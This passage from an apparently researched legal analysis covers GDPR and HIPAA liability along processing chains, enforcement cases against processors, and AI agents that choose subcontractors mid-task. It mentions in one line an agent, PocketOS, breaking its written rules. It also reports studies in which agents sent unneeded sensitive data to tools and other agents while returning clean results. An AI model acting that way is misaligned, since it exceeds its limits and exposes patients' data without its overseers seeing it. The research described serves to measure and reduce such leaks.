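If A had no contract with C, the lower ceiling would apply. A leak could trigger the higher ceiling, because data security is also one of the basic principles. When a company breaks several rules in linked operations, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious infringement. Each EU country also decides whether its regulator can fine public bodies, so in some countries a public hospital might pay nothing while A, C and D could still be fined.

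### Who compensates the patient for D's leak

Article 82, in *Chapter VIII Remedies, liability and penalties*, gives anyone who suffers damage from a GDPR infringement a right to compensation. The damage can be financial or non-material, such as distress. A controller is liable if it was involved in processing that broke the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can escape liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

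Suppose D left the stored sheets on an unprotected server, thieves copied them, and the patient lost money to fraud as a result.

| Company | When it would owe the patient compensation |
|---|---|
| Hospital | If it cannot prove that it was in no way responsible |
| Vendor A | If it engaged C without authorisation or a proper contract, or broke the hospital's instructions, and this contributed to the leak |
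| Model provider B | Probably never, since it drafted the sheet but had no part in storing it |
| Translation service C | If it engaged D without authorisation, a proper contract or sufficient guarantees, and this contributed to the leak |
| Host D | Because it failed in its own duty to keep the data secure |

The hospital is the easiest company for the patient to sue. The EDPB cites a 2024 judgment, *MediaMarktSaturn*, in which the Court of Justice held that in a claim under Article 82 the controller must prove that it kept the data appropriately secure, so the patient does not have to find out how D configured its server. The hospital's best defence would be a record of careful checks on A, C and D, although a court might still hold it responsible for D's processing on its behalf.

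The case against A depends on how it engaged C. If A had the hospital's authorisation, a proper contract and good evidence of C's security, the patient probably has no claim against A. A would still be liable to the hospital for C's failures under Article 28(4). If A's agent sent the sheet to C without authorisation, A breached its duty as a processor and may also count as a controller for the handover. A could argue that the leak would have happened anyway, for example because a translator on the hospital's approved list also stored its files with D.

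When several companies involved in the same processing are responsible for the damage, each of them owes the patient the entire sum. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. The patient can sue the hospital alone and recover everything, without proving D's share of the blame. The purpose is "full and effective compensation", according to recital 146 in the GDPR's preamble, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website.

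The hospital could then claim back the other responsible parties' shares, a right known as recourse. If D were bankrupt, the hospital would probably have to absorb D's share or try to recover it from A under Article 28(4). In either case, the patient would have the money without having to trace the chain of processors, which the hospital must do if it wants the others to contribute.

The words "same processing" could limit this right. C might argue that translating the sheet and storing it were separate operations, and that it took part only in the first. This argument is weak for C, because it chose to store the sheets with D as part of its own service. It would be stronger for B, which had finished its draft before C received anything. The hospital could not use it, because every company in the chain was working for the hospital's purposes.

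### Changes under discussion

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the law firm NautaDutilh, reports any change to Articles 28, 29 or 82 of the GDPR or to its maximum fines.

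The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, which could have affected processors indirectly. Information would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use it to identify a person, so D might have argued that the GDPR did not apply to files in which it could not identify anyone. White reports that the Council rejected the change and kept the existing definition. The Council can start negotiating with the European Parliament once Parliament has agreed its own position. NautaDutilh notes that the present rules remain fully in force until the institutions settle a final text.

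## What has GDPR enforcement done about processors and sub-processors?

European regulators have penalised companies at every level of the processing chain, from controllers that supervised their processors badly to a sub-processor that hired another company without permission. These penalties are a small part of GDPR enforcement, and the largest of them have gone to companies at or near the top of the chain. There is no clear case of a subcontractor being penalised under HIPAA.

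### Controllers that did not watch their processors

Some of Vodafone's shops in Germany belong to partner agencies, which trade under Vodafone's brand, follow its instructions and use its IT systems. Employees at some agencies invented contracts or altered existing ones at customers' expense. The German federal regulator, BfDI (2025), fined Vodafone €15 million under Article 28(1) because it had not adequately vetted and monitored the agencies. The other €30 million of the €45 million total was for weak login security on customer accounts, which had nothing to do with processors.

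According to *German Federal SA* (2025), the regulator's summary on the EDPB's website, the decision dates from 10 March 2025 and the investigation began with outside information rather than a complaint. Vodafone paid in full, dropped the partners it had caught committing fraud, and changed how it selects and audits agencies.

The Court of Justice's exception for processors that use data for their own purposes would not have helped Vodafone, because the regulator fined it for its own poor supervision, not for the fraud. The hospital could face the same charge if it approved vendor A once and never checked on it.

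McDonald's Polska, the restaurant chain's Polish company, had less control over its processor's system. It hired a public relations company, 24/7 Communication, which also ran an online module with restaurant employees' work schedules. A badly configured server exposed the employees' names, national identity numbers, some passport numbers and shifts. The EDPB's *Polish SA* (2025), a summary of the Polish regulator's decision, explains that only 24/7 could configure the system. McDonald's could have had its own administrator access but never asked for it, and the two companies did not follow their agreement's terms on audits and inspections. 24/7 Communication did not regard the module as its responsibility, but the regulator answered that the duty to secure data comes from the law and that no reading of the contract could remove it.

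In June 2025 the regulator fined both companies.

| Failing | McDonald's Polska | 24/7 Communication |
|---|---:|---:|
| Security, including McDonald's duty to design for data protection | €3,231,143 | €22,400 |
| Choice and supervision of the processor | €387,738 | |
| No written contract with a sub-processor | | €10,080 |
| Failure to involve the data protection officer | €403,892 | €11,200 |
| Total | €4,022,773 | €43,680 |

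McDonald's paid a fine 92 times as large as that of the company whose server leaked. Turnover probably explains much of the gap, since the GDPR's maximum fines rise with a company's size. A small processor may therefore have little to fear from a fine, even when it made the mistake.

Spanish regulators have also held controllers responsible for data transfers to their processors' subcontractors. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined Vodafone's Spanish company €8.15 million. Mondaq's *Spanish data protection authority issues highest GDPR fine to date* explains that one of the company's processors had used a subcontractor in Peru without the contract terms that European law requires for sending data there. Part of the fine was for that transfer, and another €4 million was for using service providers with inadequate safeguards.

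The law firm ECIJA (2024) reports that Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) fined a hospital group €200,000 but did not penalise its processor, partly because the processor had improved its security during the investigation. If a regulator treated the discharge chain the same way, A could avoid a fine by repairing its software after the leak, while the hospital would still have to pay.

### Processors that answered for their own conduct

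Capita Pension Solutions, a British company, handles personal data for more than 600 organisations that provide pensions. In March 2023 an intruder entered the network of its parent, Capita, after an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's systems raised an alert within ten minutes, but the group took 58 hours to isolate the device, although its target was one hour. The intruder stole data on 6.6 million people and then deployed ransomware. The attack affected 325 of the pension company's clients.

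The UK regulator, the ICO (2025), fined the Capita group £14 million in October 2025 under the UK's version of the GDPR. It fined Capita plc £8 million as a controller and Capita Pension Solutions £6 million as a processor. The ICO had first proposed £45 million, and it agreed to the lower sum in a settlement in which Capita admitted liability and gave up its right to appeal. The processor's share is more than three times the largest sum any business associate has paid under HIPAA. But the finding against the processor resembles the American ones because it concerned security within one corporate group, not how records passed between companies. The ICO's announcement mentions no fine against any of the 325 clients.

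A case brought by the French regulator, CNIL, against Mobius Solutions is closer to the problem of a handover. Mobius ran personalised advertising campaigns for Deezer, a music streaming service. When their contract ended, Mobius should have deleted Deezer's data, but it kept a copy covering more than 46 million users. Deezer later found its users' data on the dark web and reported the breach in November 2022. CNIL's *Data breach* (2025) announced a €1 million fine for three violations: keeping the data, using it without Deezer's instructions, and having no record of its processing.

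Mobius argued that three employees had copied the data without its knowledge. The CNIL held the company responsible anyway, because the copy was in Mobius's computing environment, alongside other customers' data. A would probably also fail if it argued that its staff did not know what its agent had done with a discharge sheet.

Mobius had also used the data to improve its own services. It described this as part of performing the contract, but the CNIL found no clause that allowed it. The CNIL penalised Mobius as a processor that had gone beyond its instructions, which is simpler to prove than that it had acted as a controller for this reuse. Model provider B or translation service C could face the same finding if it used patients' sheets to improve its software without the hospital's instruction.

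Mobius has no establishment in the European Union, but the CNIL had jurisdiction because analysing and sorting Deezer's users counted as monitoring their behaviour. A regulator would find it harder to claim jurisdiction on that ground over a translator outside the EU, since translating a sheet does not involve monitoring anyone.

Regulators can also fine a processor for not promptly telling its clients about a problem. Spanish police found more than a thousand abandoned letters with the logo of Hispapost, a delivery company that several businesses had hired. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, found that Hispapost had not told those businesses promptly and fined it €60,000, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid-2246*, an entry in a public database that the law firm CMS maintains. Hispapost admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily, which reduced the fine to €36,000.

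### Processors that hired others without permission

The nearest precedent for A sending a sheet to C without the hospital's authorisation also comes from health care. Marina Salud ran public health services around Dénia, in Spain's Valencia region, under a concession signed with the regional health ministry in 2005, according to the region's official gazette, DOGV (2024). Although Marina Salud provided the care, it was the ministry's processor. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *MARINA SALUD, S.A* reports that it engaged sub-processors without the ministry's prior consent, and that the AEPD fined it €500,000 in February 2025. The case began with a complaint from the ministry, according to 2B Advice's *These are the highest GDPR fines in April 2025* (2025), so the controller used the regulator to enforce its right to approve sub-processors.

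Only €10,080 of 24/7 Communication's fine was for the missing sub-processing contract. The company signed one after the breach, during the regulator's investigation, but was still fined for lacking one earlier. Another Spanish company, Administraciones Benipon, paid just €1,100 for sub-processing and breach notification failures together.

Denmark's regulator criticised EG, a data processor, for using an unapproved sub-processor. Several municipalities had hired EG to develop and run their financial management system. EG used ServiceNow to run its service desk and install updates, but its agreement with the municipalities did not list ServiceNow as an approved sub-processor. Clarip's *Danish Privacy Regulator* reports that the regulator found a violation of Article 28(2). Because EG had no authority to give ServiceNow the data, it also had no authority to let the data leave the EU. Clarip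 mentions no fine. In Denmark, the courts impose GDPR fines, so the regulator often goes no further than criticism on its own.

By that reasoning, an unauthorised handover to C would be more serious if C were abroad, because A would break both the rule on sub-processors and the rules on international transfers with one request, even if C kept the sheet secure.

### Penalties further down the chain

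In October 2025 the AEPD fined a sub-processor, the Spanish carrier Sending Transporte y Comunicación, for appointing another subcontractor without permission and using an inadequate data processing agreement. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *SENDING TRANSPORTE Y COMUNICACIÓN, S.A* lists an €80,000 fine for violations of Article 28(2) and (4). C would be in Sending's position if it had hired host D without authorisation. The decision confirms that the AEPD applies these duties to companies that the controller did not hire itself.

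An earlier Spanish case went at least as far down. It began with a parcel from the retailer Carrefour that a courier gave to the wrong person on 29 June 2022. One of the delivery companies, The Bee Logistics, described the chain this way:

```
Carrefour
   |
   v
Fourth Party Logistics        fined €120,000
   |
   v
Fourth Party Services
   |
   v
The Bee Logistics             fined €70,000
   |
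   v
Self-employed subcontractor
   |
   v
Courier
```

The retailer's customer complained to the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, that a stranger had learned her name and address. Bristows' *Your parcel's with a neighbour* reports that the AEPD fined Fourth Party Logistics because it had subcontracted to Bee without the retailer's authorisation or a written contract with Bee. The law firm thought the decision was new in treating the contract between processor and sub-processor as a duty under the GDPR itself, not just under the processor's agreement with the controller.

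Bee's own fine was for failing to keep the data confidential and secure. It appealed, arguing that responsibility belonged to its subcontractor, the last link in the contractual chain, who had hired the courier. Bee said it had no contact with or control over his couriers. The AEPD's *Resolución de recurso de reposición*, the decision on the appeal, records that the regulator asked Bee to produce written permission to use another processor, its contract with the subcontractor, and its instructions to him. Bee had only oral agreements with the companies on either side of it in the chain and offered WhatsApp messages as the instructions. The AEPD rejected the appeal and held that subcontracting did not relieve Bee of its responsibilities.

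The AEPD's reasoning is less clear than the result. It refers to Bee as a controller, yet relies on Article 28(4), which applies to processors. The decision doesn't explain how a delivery company three steps from the retailer came to decide why or how the customer's address was used. A company deep in a chain therefore cannot be sure which duties a regulator will apply to it. The argument "we did not choose the courier" failed whether Bee was a controller or a processor, and A could expect the same response if it said that its agent had chosen C.

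### How cases came to light, and how long they took

The table gives the origin and timing of the main cases. A blank means the regulator's announcement or the tracker's entry doesn't include that detail.

| Case | How it came to light | Event | Penalty | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Germany | Outside information, not a complaint | | March 2025 | |
| McDonald's Polska and 24/7 Communication | Breach notice from McDonald's | | June 2025 | |
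| Capita | Cyberattack, followed by at least 93 complaints | March 2023 | October 2025 | 2 years 7 months |
| Mobius Solutions | Breach notice from Deezer | Reported November 2022 | December 2025 | 3 years 1 month |
| Marina Salud | Complaint from the health ministry | | February 2025 | |
| The Bee Logistics | Complaint from a customer | June 2022 | August 2023 | 1 year 2 months |
| Sending Transporte | | | October 2025 | |

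In the cases with known dates, regulators took between one and just over three years. The count for Mobius starts with Deezer's report, so the full interval is longer. These are only three cases, but all of them took less time than the HIPAA case against BST, which settled five and a half years after the firm reported its breach.

The cases whose origins are known began after someone lost data, received the wrong treatment or passed on a tip, not with a routine inspection of contracts. The regulator then looked at how the companies had arranged their work. In the Polish case, it found that a contract was missing, though this had no obvious connection with the leak.

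### How common are such fines?

*Numbers and Figures* (CMS, 2026) reports 2,685 GDPR fines recorded by 1 March 2026, worth about €6.11 billion in total. One €1.2 billion fine on Meta makes up almost a fifth of that total. The count rises to 3,062 if fines with incomplete details are included.

CMS assigns every fine to one of nine categories, including "insufficient data processing agreement", and says that only very few fines have been for missing agreements. Its executive summaries do not give a count or total for that category, but CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2025* (2025) has enough data to estimate a rough upper limit. In March 2025, the three largest categories (legal basis, general principles and security) accounted for 1,731 of 2,245 fines, leaving 514 for the other six. At least two of those six, individuals' rights and information duties, rank above processing agreements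 in the 2026 edition. If the order was the same a year earlier, processing agreements accounted for at most a third of those 514, or 171 fines, and probably far fewer.

Fines in this category can be small. The parcel company Yunexpress paid €5,400 for using a processor without a sufficient agreement, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid-2853*. Others are larger, such as Sending's €80,000 fine.

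But the category is a poor measure of how often regulators penalise failures in a chain, because CMS files each fine under only one heading. It put Marina Salud's fine under general principles, although the whole case was about unauthorised sub-processing. It put Hispapost's under breach notification. Albor Energía, an energy company, was fined €12,000 for not properly organising its use of marketing processors. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid-2744* lists that fine under legal basis, although the only article it cites is Article 28.

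Of 116 consecutive entries in Captain Compliance's *GDPR Fine Enforcement Tracker*, which copies part of CMS's database, five cite Article 28, but only the Yunexpress fine is in the category for processing agreements. CMS filed another of the five, a €550,000 fine on Vodafone's Greek company, under security. These entries include an unusual number of old Czech cases, so the ratio may not hold for the whole database, but a search by category would clearly miss many relevant fines. The database also has a single field for "Controller / Processor", which makes it hard to count how many processors have been fined.

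Many fines never reach the CMS database. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 2,161 fines in 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. CMS added 440 in the year to March 2026, about a fifth as many. PPC Land reports 542 fines in Slovakia, averaging €865 each, and 499 in Germany, which together make up nearly half of the EDPB's total. Some regulators treat fines as confidential, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), so nobody outside those authorities can tell how many of the unpublished fines concern processors.

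A database of fines also leaves out milder measures, such as the Danish criticism of EG. In September 2025 the Latvian regulator imposed a corrective measure on the municipality of Ludza, after intruders reached databases at an IT company, ZZ Dats, in late 2024 (Datu valsts inspekcija, *Par korektīvā līdzekļa piemērošanu*, 2025). The GDPR's corrective powers include warnings, reprimands and orders, and a regulator may prefer one of these to a fine when the controller is a public body.

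### Compliance, detection or priority?

Few fines could mean that most companies obey the rules. Standard contracts make this plausible for the first hop, where a large customer usually insists on an agreement before it hands over data. The evidence of compliance is weaker further down the chain. In the parcel chain, companies that moved customers' addresses every day worked on oral agreements, and 24/7 had no contract with its sub-processor until an investigator asked about it. Regulators noticed these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how common such gaps are. But the BfDI, which sees more than the published cases, says companies often fail to monitor their processors adequately.

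Low detection is a better explanation. People complain about what they can see, such as a lost parcel or an unwanted advertisement, but they can't see that two companies lack a contract. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) identifies complaints as among the most important drivers of enforcement. The patient in the discharge chain might complain about the leak but would have no way of knowing whether A had permission to use C. The hospital could complain, as the Valencian ministry did, if it knew that C was involved. A breach can reveal the whole arrangement, but an unauthorised sub-processor that never loses data may never be noticed.

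Priorities also matter, mainly because regulators have far more cases than they can pursue. BDO's *La AEPD en 2025* reports that the Spanish regulator received 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than the year before, and imposed 325 fines. The share of complaints it resolved fell from 96% to 76%. In the countries DLA Piper surveyed, organisations reported an average of 443 breaches a day in the year to January 2026, up 22%. European regulators also chose transparency rather than subcontracting as the subject of their coordinated enforcement for 2026. However, CMS sees growing scrutiny of how companies oversee their processors, and most of the larger cases described here date from 2025. Regulators seem willing to act on the subcontracting failures they find, but they rarely look for them.

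The Digital Omnibus could make such failures harder to find. DLA Piper explains that the Commission's proposal would require companies to notify regulators only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. Regulators would have more time for serious incidents, and companies would probably still have to report a leak of passport numbers or medical records. But regulators would hear about fewer minor breaches, which can be the first sign that a company has passed data to someone it had no permission to use.

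## Do these rules work when an agent picks its own subcontractors?

HIPAA and the GDPR both assume that people choose each contractor and agree on terms before any data moves. The table compares what the two laws require of the hospital's chain, which consists of vendor A, model provider B, translation service C and host D.

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who must know whom | Each company must know the contractors it hires. The hospital need not know C or D. | The hospital must be able to name A, B, C and D. |
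| Who must consent | Nobody above the company that does the hiring, unless a contract requires it | The hospital, in writing, before A or C brings in another company |
| What must be in writing | A business associate agreement (BAA) at every hop | The hospital's authorisation, its instructions, and a data protection contract at every hop |
| Who pays | Each violator pays its own penalty. A company can also pay for a contractor that is legally its agent. | Each violator pays its own fine. Each company responsible for the damage owes the patient the full amount and can recover the others' shares. |
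| Who can sue | Not the patient. The health department (HHS) and state attorneys general enforce the law. | The patient, against the hospital or any responsible processor. Regulators can also act. |

### A choice made in seconds

If the hospital approves each sub-processor by name, A's agent has to stop when it finds C and wait for an answer. Even with a general authorisation, A has to give the hospital time to object. An agent that finds C, sends the sheet and receives a translation within a minute meets neither requirement. This problem doesn't arise under HIPAA because A does not need the hospital's permission to hire C.

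The hospital cannot solve this problem by vetting every possible translator in advance. *Ads for Agents* (2026) counted 332,130 internet addresses that offered tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Many may not work, but the researchers got usable results from 79,892 servers when they called a selection of harmless, read-only tools. Only a few of those servers would be translators, but new translators can appear at any time.

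These services can also disappear. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that a scan in July 2026 confirmed 464 active MCP servers, and that 193 of them (41.6%) were missing three days later. The scans covered a small part of the internet, and some of the missing servers may have come back. But if C leaks a sheet and has shut down, the hospital has no one at C to answer its questions or delete the remaining copies.

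### The Spanish guidance on agents

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 71 pages of guidance on how existing GDPR duties apply to AI agents. In March 2026, the law firm Freshfields wrote in *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* that no other European authority had published anything of comparable depth.

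The AEPD regards an agent as a means of processing data, so the controller remains responsible however much the agent does by itself. The law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy, describes this as a distinction between execution and responsibility. A and the hospital answer for the handover to C even if A's agent carries it out. DeMott reached a similar result in agency law by treating software as an instrument of its user.

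The AEPD determines an outside service's role by asking what role the service would have if no agent were involved, and then considering any extra data that the agent's components handle. The role depends mainly on what data the service receives and whose purposes it uses them for.

| What happens to the data | Role of the outside service | Example in the discharge chain |
|---|---|---|
| It receives no personal data and cannot link the request to a user | None | C, if A removes everything that could identify the patient or the nurse |
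| It receives no personal data about the patient but links requests to a user, for instance to remember earlier ones | Processor | C, if it keeps a history for the nurse who requested the sheet |
| It receives personal data to help with the hospital's task | Processor | B, which reads the record, and C, if the sheet identifies the patient |
| It receives personal data for its own purposes | Controller | An insurer whose agent checks whether the patient's policy covers a drug |

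The hospital buys the whole agent as a service, so A is its processor and the rules on sub-processors apply to B and C. The AEPD's examples concern services that an agent contacts directly, and D is one step further down the chain. But D stores identifiable sheets for the hospital's task, so it is also a sub-processor under the same test.

The insurer's case is adapted from an AEPD example in which a health facility sends an insurer details of treatment costs. A contract between processor and sub-processor would not be appropriate for the insurer, because it does not work for the hospital. The hospital would instead need a legal reason to disclose the data. A's agent therefore has to distinguish sub-processors from independent organisations, which may be hard for software because both receive a request and return a reply.

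The AEPD also expects the hospital to map where the data go, identify each outside company's role, review its contract or terms of service, and tell patients about additional recipients. Most of this requires knowing about C beforehand, so although the guidance is clear about who answers for C, it offers no way to authorise C in the middle of a task. It recommends limiting which services the agent can reach, and Freshfields's list of practical safeguards includes whitelisting, which blocks every service that is not on an approved list.

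The guidance also includes the "rule of 2", which began in browser security and which others later adapted for AI agents. Freshfields explains that an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and acts autonomously. A's agent does all three if it takes text from an unknown translator, holds the patient's record and issues the sheet itself. Under this rule, either a person must check the result or A must stop its agent from doing one of the three.

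Other regulators have said less. In a January 2026 report, the UK's ICO listed the difficulty of determining controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain as a new risk of agentic AI. The ICO appears less confident than the AEPD that the existing roles are easy to apply. The report sets no formal expectations, and the ICO says it is not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The Dutch regulator warned in February 2026 that organisations remain fully accountable under the GDPR when they use highly autonomous agents with broad access to their systems, Inside Privacy reports.

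### Signed contracts and click-through terms

A contract made quickly can still be valid. The GDPR accepts electronic contracts, and HIPAA does not require a handwritten signature. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets the main administrator of a customer's Enterprise account accept its BAA with a click in the account settings, but that administrator is a person with authority over the account. For API access, which software companies such as A would normally use, the administrator must sign a BAA and then ask Anthropic to enable the service for health data. A's agent could not do all of this while a patient waits for a discharge sheet.

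The harder problems are what the terms contain and who accepts them. C's ordinary terms of service may cover price and acceptable use but not include the promises that a BAA or Article 28 requires. Some services do not explain how they handle data at all. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) examined 109 domains run by outside services that customised versions of ChatGPT used. OpenAI required a link to a privacy policy for each but did not review the policies, and only 92 of the domains had one the researchers could open. One link was a placeholder the developer had never replaced. Even a working privacy policy usually only describes a company's practices, which would not satisfy either law.

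If C does offer suitable terms, A's agent might accept them by itself. The AEPD warns that an agent could consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf to get access to a service, by mistake or because of an attack. Terms accepted this way might let C reuse the sheets to train its own translation model, which A's contract with the hospital probably forbids. The AEPD accepts that new relationships with outside services can be lawful, but not if the agent can consent automatically without some control. A could program its agent to accept only a standard contract, but then A's lawyers would have approved the terms in advance.

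### Where the model providers' coverage stops

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish lists of the features their BAAs cover. The lists matter because A's agent may reach C through a feature of B's product, and A might assume that its BAA with B covers the whole request.

Anthropic's business associate agreement (BAA), its contract for handling health data under HIPAA, generally does not extend to outside services that Claude uses. As of November 2026, the BAA covers chat, web search and research. Customers can also use MCP servers and connectors, which link Claude to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, but the BAA does not cover data that these features send to third parties. The same exclusion applies to outside MCP servers that a customer reaches through the API, and to Claude's browser extension.

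The BAA's coverage depends more on whether work stays within Anthropic's systems than on how many agents handle it. With the right settings, it covers a feature that runs many Claude subagents from a single script. Work sent to another company needs its own agreement, even if it is only one request to an outside translator.

OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* is harder to interpret. It lists plugins, apps and Dots (OpenAI's personal agents) as covered features, but adds that a feature's availability does not determine whether the BAA covers a connected third-party service. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI says the BAA does not apply to outside services that the software on a customer's computer accesses. OpenAI also excludes browser use and network access for tasks that ChatGPT performs in the cloud.

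For customers with health data, ChatGPT searches OpenAI's own index instead of sending queries to providers such as Bing. B could similarly have its own model translate the sheet. That would remove C and D from the chain, but the hospital would still have to check the translation.

These exclusions are reasonable from B's point of view, since B did not choose C and cannot promise how C will behave. A therefore needs its own BAA with C, even if B's servers send the request to C. The hospital cannot fill the gap with its own BAA either, because Anthropic's BAA covers only the organisation that accepted it.

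An employee can also create an uncovered hop without telling anyone. Anthropic's coding and office tools allow local MCP servers, which staff set up on their own computers, unless an administrator blocks them. Anthropic advises administrators to tell staff to keep health information out of these servers. This relies on staff remembering the advice, and an agent with access to both a health record and a local server may not follow it.

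The contract can add further limits. A version of OpenAI's healthcare addendum, apparently from November 2024 and possibly since replaced, forbids customers from sending health information to third-party services offered through its products. It also makes OpenAI hold its own subcontractors to the same restrictions, as HIPAA requires. If B used this contract, those restrictions would pass down to any company B hired, but not to C. A European hospital could not rely on a BAA for this and would have to check B's data processing terms against Article 28.

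### The odds that every hop has a contract

If each handover independently has a 95% chance of a valid contract, the chance that five handovers all have one is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

| Chance at each handover | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real rate. It may be lower than 95% at the far end of a chain, where the Spanish parcel companies worked on oral agreements. But the chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because a company that is careful about its own contracts probably prefers careful suppliers. That would make a complete set of contracts more likely than the table shows.

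The same 77% also means something different when an agent picks the companies. If a hospital sends 10,000 sheets a year through one fixed chain of five handovers, a missing contract affects all the sheets or none of them, and a lawyer who finds the gap only has to close it once. If the agent builds a new chain for each sheet, about 2,260 sheets pass through at least one handover without a contract. These gaps are spread across many companies, some of which the agent will never use again, so no single contract can close them all.

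### Instructions and goals

Article 28 of the GDPR allows A to process patients' data only on the hospital's documented instructions. The hospital's request, "prepare a discharge sheet that this patient can read", is an instruction that A can document. But the agent chooses the steps, and one of them is sending the sheet to C.

The ICO, the UK regulator, explains in *Data protection and privacy risks* that people can describe tasks much less specifically to language models than in traditional programming, so an agent may misinterpret what they want. The AEPD adds that the same input can lead to very different actions at different times if nobody controls the agent's sources and the services it uses. A test in which the agent chose a suitable translator on Monday would therefore be weak evidence about which one it will choose on Friday.

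The GDPR requires the hospital to decide who receives the data. It cannot leave that decision to A's agent by giving a broad instruction that doesn't mention recipients. HIPAA is easier to satisfy. If the BAA permits A to use records to prepare discharge documents, it probably covers translation, whoever does it, but A would still need a BAA with C.

The hospital can keep the goal flexible and add fixed limits. For example, it could allow the agent to send only the text of the sheet, and only to named translators, and require it to stop if none of them handles the language. The agent would still plan the work, but the hospital would have made the decisions that the GDPR reserves for it. Software needs to enforce these limits by checking each request, because the PocketOS agent broke the written rules it was given.

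### Minimum necessary data and a full context window

HIPAA requires A to make reasonable efforts to send C only the minimum necessary information, and the GDPR similarly limits data to what the purpose requires. A's agent works from a context window, the text its model can take into account at one time. That text may include the patient's entire record, and the agent can copy any of it into a request.

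*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. A weather service needs only the city. If the agent also sends the centre's name and address, it reveals that the user probably has cancer. Software that looks for people's names and identity numbers would miss this, because a hospital's name is not normally private.

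Several experiments have measured this kind of oversharing. Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), with and without instructions to protect privacy. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested four newer models from Chinese companies on 120 invented tasks, a third of which concerned health care, such as booking a clinic or using a pharmacy. Each task had labels for which information the agent could send, which it should ask the user about first, and which it should withhold.

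*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined the information agents pass to each other. It used older models to run 1,000 scenarios in which a coordinating agent gave work to others, and analysed 4,979 completed runs. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 ordinary requests, such as a status update for a manager, while private information was visible in the user's other apps.

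| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Li and Xu, no privacy instructions | Requests to tools that contained unneeded sensitive data | 81–88% |
| Li and Xu, with privacy instructions | The same | 36–76% |
| Fu and Fu, invented tasks | Items sent that the agent should have withheld or asked about | About 80% |
| Fu and Fu, tools from 26 public MCP servers | Tasks in which the agent sent at least one such item | 92% |
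| El Yagoubi and colleagues, messages between agents | Runs with unneeded sensitive data | 69% |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues, final output | The same | 27% |
| Goel and Gurevych | Scenarios in which the agent disclosed something it should not have | 14–98%, depending on the model |

The agents in Fu and Fu's main test completed 96% of their tasks, so a user who judged them by results would have noticed little wrong. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a clean appointment confirmation. A hospital that reads only the finished discharge sheet would likewise not know what C received.

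Leak rates can differ greatly between models. In Goel and Gurevych's test, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although Gemini was better at including the information the task required. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Even at the lower rate, a hospital that prepares thousands of sheets could have hundreds of leaks.

Goel and Gurevych used a search program to find scenarios that prompted other models to leak, so their percentages don't estimate how often agents overshare in real use. They advise readers to use the rates only to compare agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues studied agents that belonged to one system, so the messages did not pass between companies. People also disagree about what a task requires. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) built 265 workplace scenarios, including hospital discharge decisions,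 and human reviewers agreed with the labels for appropriate information in 86.5% of cases.

Even so, Gupta and colleagues found that leading models did not reliably filter out inappropriate information and were more likely to pass it on when it looked relevant to the task. That is a particular risk for A, because much of a medical record looks relevant to a discharge sheet. Giving each agent only part of the data reduced leaks, largely because the agents shared less overall, but it also made them less useful.

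Telling an agent to protect privacy is a poor solution. In Fu and Fu's test, this instruction cut improper releases to 8% or less, but task success fell to between 48% and 87%. Their own tool, ArguShield, worked better. Before the agent sends a request, ArguShield checks where each piece of information came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this recipient should have it. It then sends the information, removes it or asks the user. Improper releases fell to 9% on standard tasks and 6% on high-risk ones, while task success stayed at about 97% if the user approved every item the tool asked about.

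Fu and Fu simulated those approvals, and real users may click "yes" without reading. The tool asked about roughly a fifth of all items, which would be tiresome on a busy ward, and it does not check messages between agents. Still, it gives A a practical way to reduce oversharing. If A knew about these results and still let its agent send whole records to translators, it would struggle to argue that it had made reasonable efforts.

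A contract can say that a customer sends only the necessary data even when its agent sends more. In the older version of OpenAI's addendum, OpenAI and the customer agree that all health information the customer sends "is the minimum necessary". If B used that wording, A would be promising something that these experiments suggest its agent often fails to do. The clause could help B in a dispute with A, but HHS is not a party to it and could still find that A had sent too much.

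### A wrong dose with every data rule satisfied

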